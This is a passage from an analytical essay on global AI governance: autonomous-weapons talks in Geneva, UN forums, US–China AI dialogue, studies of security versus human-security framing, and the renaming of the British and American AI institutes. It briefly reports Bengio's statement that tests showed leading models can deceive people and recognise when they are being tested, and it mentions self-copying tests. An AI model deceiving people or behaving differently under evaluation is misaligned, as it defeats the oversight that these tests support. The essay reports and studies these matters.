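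States that join a separate treaty could stay in the convention and keep pressing for common rules there, as members of the mine treaty have done. States could also negotiate in the General Assembly, which adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by majority vote and in December 2024 voted 166 to 3 to hold consultations on autonomous weapons. Every state could take part there and none would have a veto, but the Assembly could not make Russia or the United States sign a treaty.

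On this evidence, supporters of a treaty should start drafting a separate text now. Waiting until 2028 would do little harm to their position in the convention, where they can keep their seats, but it would give armies two more years to buy the weapons and plan around them. The strongest reason for caution is that some of the 100 supporters, especially America's allies, might not join talks outside the convention.

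### Who speaks and who decides in the wider talks

The weapons convention is one of several forums where governments discuss AI. These forums differ a good deal in who can speak and who can vote.

| Forum | Who may speak | Who decides | What it produced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons convention | The 128 parties, and observers if no party objects | All parties, by consensus | A mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 |
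| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Governments, companies, researchers, civic groups | Nobody, since it has no power to bind anyone | Proposals, and a second session in May 2027 |
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Forty experts, each in a personal capacity | The experts settle the findings, and the General Assembly appoints the experts | A warning about catastrophic harm |
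| Security Council debate, 24 November | Members, and other states and guests whom they admit | Fifteen members, five of them with a veto | Speeches |
| US–China talks | Two governments | The two presidents | A dialogue, a channel for incidents, spoken assurances |

The Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, is the most open of these talks. Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) quotes Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, as saying that AI is "too consequential to be shaped by a few". Much of the agenda fits human security as its founders conceived it. Guterres asked for safety tests before any AI system reaches children, for access to AI for developing countries, and for people rather than machines to make high-stakes decisions in courts, hospitals and policing. Under his proposed child safety pledge, a system that detected a child in distress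 would have to stop and connect the child to a person. But a pledge binds only those who make it, and a country that objects to how an American company treats its children can only voice its objection.

The scientific panel gives every government the same evidence, which matters most to those with no AI laboratories or testing institutes of their own. In June it warned that AI could "cause catastrophic harm, either on its own or due to malicious users". Yoshua Bengio, its co-chair, told the Dialogue that tests had shown leading models can deceive people and recognise when they are being tested. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States against, so the panel would not exist if the Assembly had needed consensus. But the panel cannot make a company hand over its test results, so it depends on what companies and governments choose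 to share.

The Security Council can, in principle, bind states. In its open debate on 24 November, Guterres called for common baselines and testing methods for the most advanced AI systems, with independent oversight. He wanted the companies held to account as the makers of aircraft and medicines are. He added that most states have had little say in the technologies that will shape their futures, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Any resolution imposing such measures would need the consent of the United States, Russia and China.

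At the same debate, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged governments to "avoid overstretching the concept of national security", according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). His appeal resembles the human security critique, but he was defending countries' right to obtain technology, presumably with American export controls in mind. He also opposed interference in states' internal affairs, which would rule out much of what outsiders might do to help people surveilled by their own government.

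Two months earlier, on 23 September, the Council had held a high-level meeting on AI and invited Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and the model-hosting company Hugging Face to speak. Xinhua reported that all four said rapid progress brought risks. The companies know things the Council needs to hear, but no warehouse worker or hospital administrator was invited, so the people most exposed to the technology had to rely on their governments to speak for them. Michael Kratsios, representing the United States, said that rapid progress was no reason to pause. The Russian delegate wanted each state to decide how to keep AI under human control, which was also Russia's position on weapons.

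The talks between the United States and China involve the fewest people and may matter most for the danger of a race. Axios reported that, after a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. In *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Catherine Thorbecke writes that Trump spoke of agreement on some "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. American Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement.

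In the same month, American officials described human involvement in military decisions as settled with China and resisted a binding rule about it in Geneva. Each president can interpret a spoken assurance between them in his own way, and nobody else can invoke it. Still, if success depends on agreement among the great powers, as Sears argued, a working channel for communicating about incidents could do more to prevent a catastrophe than a treaty that neither country joins. Neither government has said whether it would pass on a warning to the rest of the world.

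### Military AI and AI that companies build

The deadlock in Geneva shows that two well-armed states can and will hold off rules on military AI that about a hundred others want, even when the rules are mostly about protecting civilians. Human security methods put the subject on the agenda and won a majority, but they did not give that majority a way to decide.

The outcome in Geneva is much weaker evidence about general-purpose AI, because governments there were deciding whether to limit their own armies. Regulating a company limits someone else, and governments can start at home without Russia's agreement. A government that would never let foreigners inspect its drones may be willing to make a chatbot developer test its product. Importing countries can also use access to their markets as leverage over companies, which they cannot do with a foreign army.

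That difference shouldn't be exaggerated. The American government voted against a scientific panel that has no power over anyone, so its resistance goes beyond weapons. It also regards the leading AI companies as a national asset, and the more its armed forces rely on these companies' models, the more it will see rules for the companies as rules for the military.

The existing forums also leave gaps. The General Assembly limited the Global Dialogue and the scientific panel to non-military AI, while the weapons convention applies only to armed conflict. Suppose a general-purpose model draws up a list of people to bomb and an officer approves each name after a few seconds. The system may not count as an autonomous weapon because a person gave the order, and the Dialogue cannot discuss it because the use is military. If a police force sends an armed drone against demonstrators outside an armed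 conflict, the convention doesn't apply. Supporters of human security would worry about that case as much as any, since the danger comes from the victims' own government.

The experts' text is modestly encouraging on loss of control. According to the group's chairman, it requires that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect. Russia and the United States accepted this, presumably because a commander has no use for a weapon that may attack his own troops. The same reasoning should apply to general-purpose systems. But the references to reliability and predictability disappeared from the text, although every army wants both. Governments may agree that a system must be controllable and still refuse to let anyone else check that it is.

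## Whether a change of framing changes opinion and policy

Supporters of all four views assume that governments would act differently if they described AI differently. That may be wrong, because intense rivalry could cause both nationalist language and a refusal to cooperate, as it may have in the ten cases Sears compared.

The language governments use to describe a danger can easily look like a cause of their failure to agree on limits. Suppose, as an invented example, that a researcher studies 80 attempts to agree on limits for dangerous technologies and records how governments described the danger, how intense their rivalry was and whether each attempt failed.

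| | National language | Humanity-wide language |
|---|---|---|
| Intense rivalry | 24 of 30 failed (80%) | 8 of 10 failed (80%) |
| Mild rivalry | 2 of 10 failed (20%) | 6 of 30 failed (20%) |
| All attempts | 26 of 40 failed (65%) | 14 of 40 failed (35%) |

Attempts at agreement failed nearly twice as often when governments used the language of national security. But at any given level of rivalry, they failed just as often whichever language governments used, which suggests that changing the language would not have prevented the failures.

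Researchers can separate the effect of language from that of rivalry by randomly assigning people to read about either a threat to the nation or a threat to humanity, so that the two groups do not differ in other ways. They can also look for times when the language changed but the interests stayed the same. If policy then changed to match the language, the framing probably mattered.

### Patterns in policy documents

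Most research on how governments frame AI examines what officials and experts have written, not whether the framing changes opinion or policy. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, collected 25 American texts from government bodies, technical organisations and the press, and marked passages with 30 codes such as "adversary" and "regulation". Government texts used both the language of threats, which calls for emergency measures, and the language of risks, which calls for lasting precautions. Technical groups mostly described a danger to all of humanity, though Aschenbrenner was an exception.

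The sharpest contrast is between the 2019 report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. "Militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of all codings in the report and 1.60 per cent in the order, while "regulation" rose from 3.34 to 20.32 per cent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an institution's mandate explains much of this difference, since a security commission exists to look for adversaries. They also consider whether the president's politics matter, but find the evidence inconclusive. The two documents came from different administrations, one before ChatGPT's release and one after, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of the mandate.

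Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared American, European and Chinese policy texts from 2023 to 2025 by measuring which words appear close together. Their software moved a window of 15 words through the texts. It then scored each pair of words by how much more often they shared a window than chance would predict:

score = ln[p(a,b) ÷ (p(a) × p(b))] ÷ −ln p(a,b)

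Here p(a) and p(b) are the shares of windows that contain each word, and p(a,b) is the share that contains both. Suppose "safety" is in 10 per cent of windows and "health" is in 5 per cent. If both appear in 0.5 per cent of windows, the share expected by chance, the score is 0. If both appear in 4 per cent, the score is about 0.65.

In the European texts, "safety" was closest to "health" (0.52), and in the American texts it was closest to "robustness" (0.38). In the Chinese texts, *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments regulate different things under one name. Europe certifies products, the United States tries to make systems reliable, and China supervises services that could disturb social order. If so, governments could sign a declaration on "AI safety" without agreeing on much.

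The evidence for the American result is weak, however. "Robustness" appears in only 15 windows of text, and a single use of the word would produce that many if the window moves forward one word at a time. The published scores also imply that the whole American network is based on only about 2,000 windows. The evidence for the European link is much stronger, because "health" appears in 975 windows.

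Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, read 31 documents from the same three powers, published between 2015 and 2023, and were struck by the similarities. All three governments present AI as a tool for solving social problems, treat its risks as manageable and regard it as a military capability. They differ mostly in emphasis. European documents stress human oversight, Chinese documents stress technical flaws that make systems unpredictable, and American documents stress teamwork between people and machines. Two researchers each coded half of the documents and then discussed the difficult points, so the study does not measure how often they would have coded the same passage the same way.

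One study of the three powers found that they were governing different things, while another found that they largely shared a vision. Both may be right, since words can cluster differently in documents that contain similar promises. But the two studies give different impressions of whether cooperation is possible.

None of this research can show what effect the language had. A defence ministry writes about adversaries because its job is to identify them, and it would probably buy the same weapons if it used different language. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts may not match enforcement. They still attribute coordination failures to governments regulating different things, and argue that this undermines explanations based on competition for power. Their data do not support that conclusion, because rival powers could produce the same texts.

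### Experiments on the public

One experiment compared national rivalry with common humanity directly. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from a research centre then based at Oxford, describes how 2,000 Americans first read that their country and China were investing billions of dollars in an AI arms race. A control group read nothing more. The others read one of three short news articles:

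| Article | Message | Person quoted |
|---|---|---|
| National rivalry | The United States should invest heavily to stay ahead of China | A National Security Council official |
| Danger of the race | The race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war | Elon Musk |
| Common humanity | The same warning, with an appeal to use AI for the good of all people | Stephen Hawking |

Everyone then rated two statements, one in favour of more investment in military AI and one in favour of cooperating with China even if that meant giving up some American advantages. Only the article on the danger of the race had a clear effect. It lowered agreement with the statement on military investment by 27 per cent, according to GovAI, but did not clearly raise support for cooperation.

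This is some evidence that describing a danger can change opinion, but very little evidence that the choice of referent object can. The article on common humanity contained the same warning of war and added an appeal to everyone's interests, yet it had no clear effect. The comparison is imperfect because the articles also quoted different people, and some readers may have trusted Musk more than Hawking. All the respondents, including the control group, had also just read about a race with China, so they all answered with the national framing in mind.

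The experiment could also have missed smaller effects. GovAI (2019) assigned people to the groups with equal probability, so each group had about 500 members. With groups of that size, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected on a yes-or-no question is about nine percentage points. Detecting a difference of three points would take about 4,400 people in each group. GovAI also tested the effect of three articles on responses to two statements, and a single clear result among those six comparisons needs repeating.

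Other experiments varied the kind of harm. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments in which 10,800 people saw news headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits of AI. Respondents worried much more about immediate harms than existential ones. According to a University of Zurich summary, this concern persisted even after apocalyptic warnings. Supporters of human security therefore have less reason to fear that talk of extinction will make the public forget about discrimination or lost jobs. However, people who worry about a harm may not support a particular law to address it.

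Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Each person saw four of 18 messages at a time, picked the most and least compelling, and repeated this 15 times. Messages about jobs and children did best. Those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, and existential risk came last.

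That ranking favours the broad version of human security, but it only compares the 18 messages with each other and doesn't show that any of them moved people. Each theme had only three messages, and the wording of one lowered the average for mental health. In focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Several of the researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, which is a reason to repeat the test independently.

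How AI is described can affect support for regulating it, at least when the description makes AI look better or worse. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, gave 2,142 Americans positive or negative accounts of AI's effect on the environment. The positive account lowered support for regulation and raised support for subsidies. However, these accounts differed in how good they made AI seem, whereas national and human security framings differ in whom policy should protect.

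An older experiment on climate change is a limited substitute for a direct comparison of the two framings. In a study published in 2012, Teresa Myers and colleagues randomly gave 1,127 Americans an article that described climate change as a danger to the environment, public health or national security. The health article was the most likely to make readers hopeful, while the national security article seemed to anger some who already doubted the problem. This counts against the hope that security language wins over sceptics, but the experiment measured emotions rather than votes, and Americans had already argued about climate change for years.

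A better experiment on AI would keep the facts, the speaker and the severity of the danger constant. Everyone could read about the flaw in the electricity grids from the earlier example, with one group told it threatens the army and another told it threatens patients in many countries. Both groups would then say whether they wanted the government to warn foreign grid operators. The design could also borrow from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), an experiment on another question. It records people's views before and after they read, and includes a set of alarming articles to check that a single reading session can shift opinion at all.

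### Does policy follow opinion?

Even a framing that changed many minds might not change policy, because governments already depart from what their citizens want. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. Respondents chose between pairs of invented proposals whose features varied at random. They chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. Their preferences for government over company control and for international over national rules were about a quarter as large.

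Lundgren and Tallberg judge the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and the market, the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans. The experiment is less encouraging for supporters of an international agreement, because the public was least interested in international rules in the two countries that matter most for an AI race. Chinese respondents preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference. But the preference for international rules was stronger for AI in warfare than for AI in policing or at work, which suggests that thinking about war does not always make people want national solutions.

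American polls also suggest that many people accept both the AI race and limits on it. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* interprets its results as broadly in line with the White House's talk of a race. Pew Research Center (2026), which asked 3,488 adults in June, found that 43 per cent considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most of 2,702 registered voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. These answers are compatible, and in the GovAI experiment, too, support for military investment was almost uncorrelated with support for cooperation (−0.05).

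Politicians can ignore public preferences about AI because few people base their vote on it. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mostly decide it. In securitization theory, too, the audience that accepts a threat may be a small circle of officials. An experiment on the general public may therefore test the wrong audience.

There is some evidence that ideas influenced that smaller circle. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how American policy circles came to believe, after ChatGPT's release, that human-level AI was imminent and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. The people it names include Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Oxford and later worked at the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Concern for humanity can evidently lead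 people into national security work.

But the timing suggests that this belief had a limited effect. The United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT appeared. The new belief may have helped to tighten the controls later, but the older rivalry had already produced them. It is similarly hard to tell which framing led to HIV funding, because officials had called AIDS a security threat before Bush funded treatment as a work of mercy.

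People can also choose a framing because it serves their interests. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that the idea of an arms race lets governments profess support for "responsible AI" while putting off concrete limits. If a company already opposes regulation, persuading its lobbyists to talk about human security will not change what they ask for. The arms-race framing may still help the company persuade legislators, because it makes refusing regulation sound patriotic.

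Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells suggest that the referent object matters less than the danger officials have in mind and the measures they choose. A government that puts the nation first may fear an engineered epidemic on its own soil and make AI companies limit what their models can do in biology, which would protect people everywhere. If it fears losing the AI race instead, it may cut corners on safety. This fits the GovAI result, in which a warning about the race had more effect than an appeal to humanity.

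### Two institutes change their names

In 2025 Britain and the United States each renamed a government institute that tests advanced AI. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February, and its American counterpart became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. If renaming an institute changes its priorities, the work of both should have changed afterwards.

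| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks | Test models for dangerous abilities, social harms including bias, weak safeguards and loss of control | Develop standards for testing models and authenticating AI-made content, and help researchers study new risks and known harms |
| Tasks under the new name | Focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, with a new team on criminal misuse and no focus on bias or free speech | Run voluntary tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, assess rivals' models, and resist foreign rules considered burdensome |
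| Examples of work since | Tests of whether models can copy themselves, a £15 million fund for alignment research, and studies of political persuasion and emotional reliance on AI | Security tests of American models with their makers, and an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek |

The British government announced the change in *Tackling AI Security Risks to Unleash Growth and Deliver Plan for Change*, which Khlaaf and West cite. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change, and he was largely right. Researchers there kept studying loss of control, which involves no hostile state, and social harms such as manipulation. The same party was in office before and after, so this is close to a change in language without a change in interests.

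The exception is bias. The institute's founding paper had listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the harms it would investigate, but the announcement ruled out a focus on bias. That is a loss for anyone the police arrest after a false facial match, but the new name probably didn't cause it. Three days earlier, at a summit in Paris, the American vice-president had attacked "hand-wringing about safety", and Britain had joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. Britain's wish to stay close to Washington could explain both the name and the narrower list of harms.

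Priorities moved further in the United States. In September 2025 the center evaluated DeepSeek's models, comparing their abilities and security with those of American models and measuring how often they repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Both parts of the evaluation reflect a government's concern with a rival. By the summer of 2026 the center was taking part in the private talks with AI companies about encryption.

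The institute's new name dropped "Safety" but did not add "security", and it explains little of this shift either. A new president took office in January 2025 and revoked Biden's order on AI the same day, five months before the name changed. Part of the shift began earlier, in November 2024, when the institute set up a task force with defence, energy and homeland security officials to test models for national security risks.

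The name change may still have helped the American institute survive. The new administration associated "AI safety" with censorship and excessive regulation, and it might have closed an institute that kept the phrase. If so, the change preserved a staff able to test models for biological and cyber dangers, though the institute also took on tasks that serve an AI race. The British institute will provide a cleaner test over the next few years. If its research on loss of control shrinks while its research on crime and hostile states grows, and no change of government or budget explains the shift, the word "security" will have had more influence than the institute's first publications suggest.
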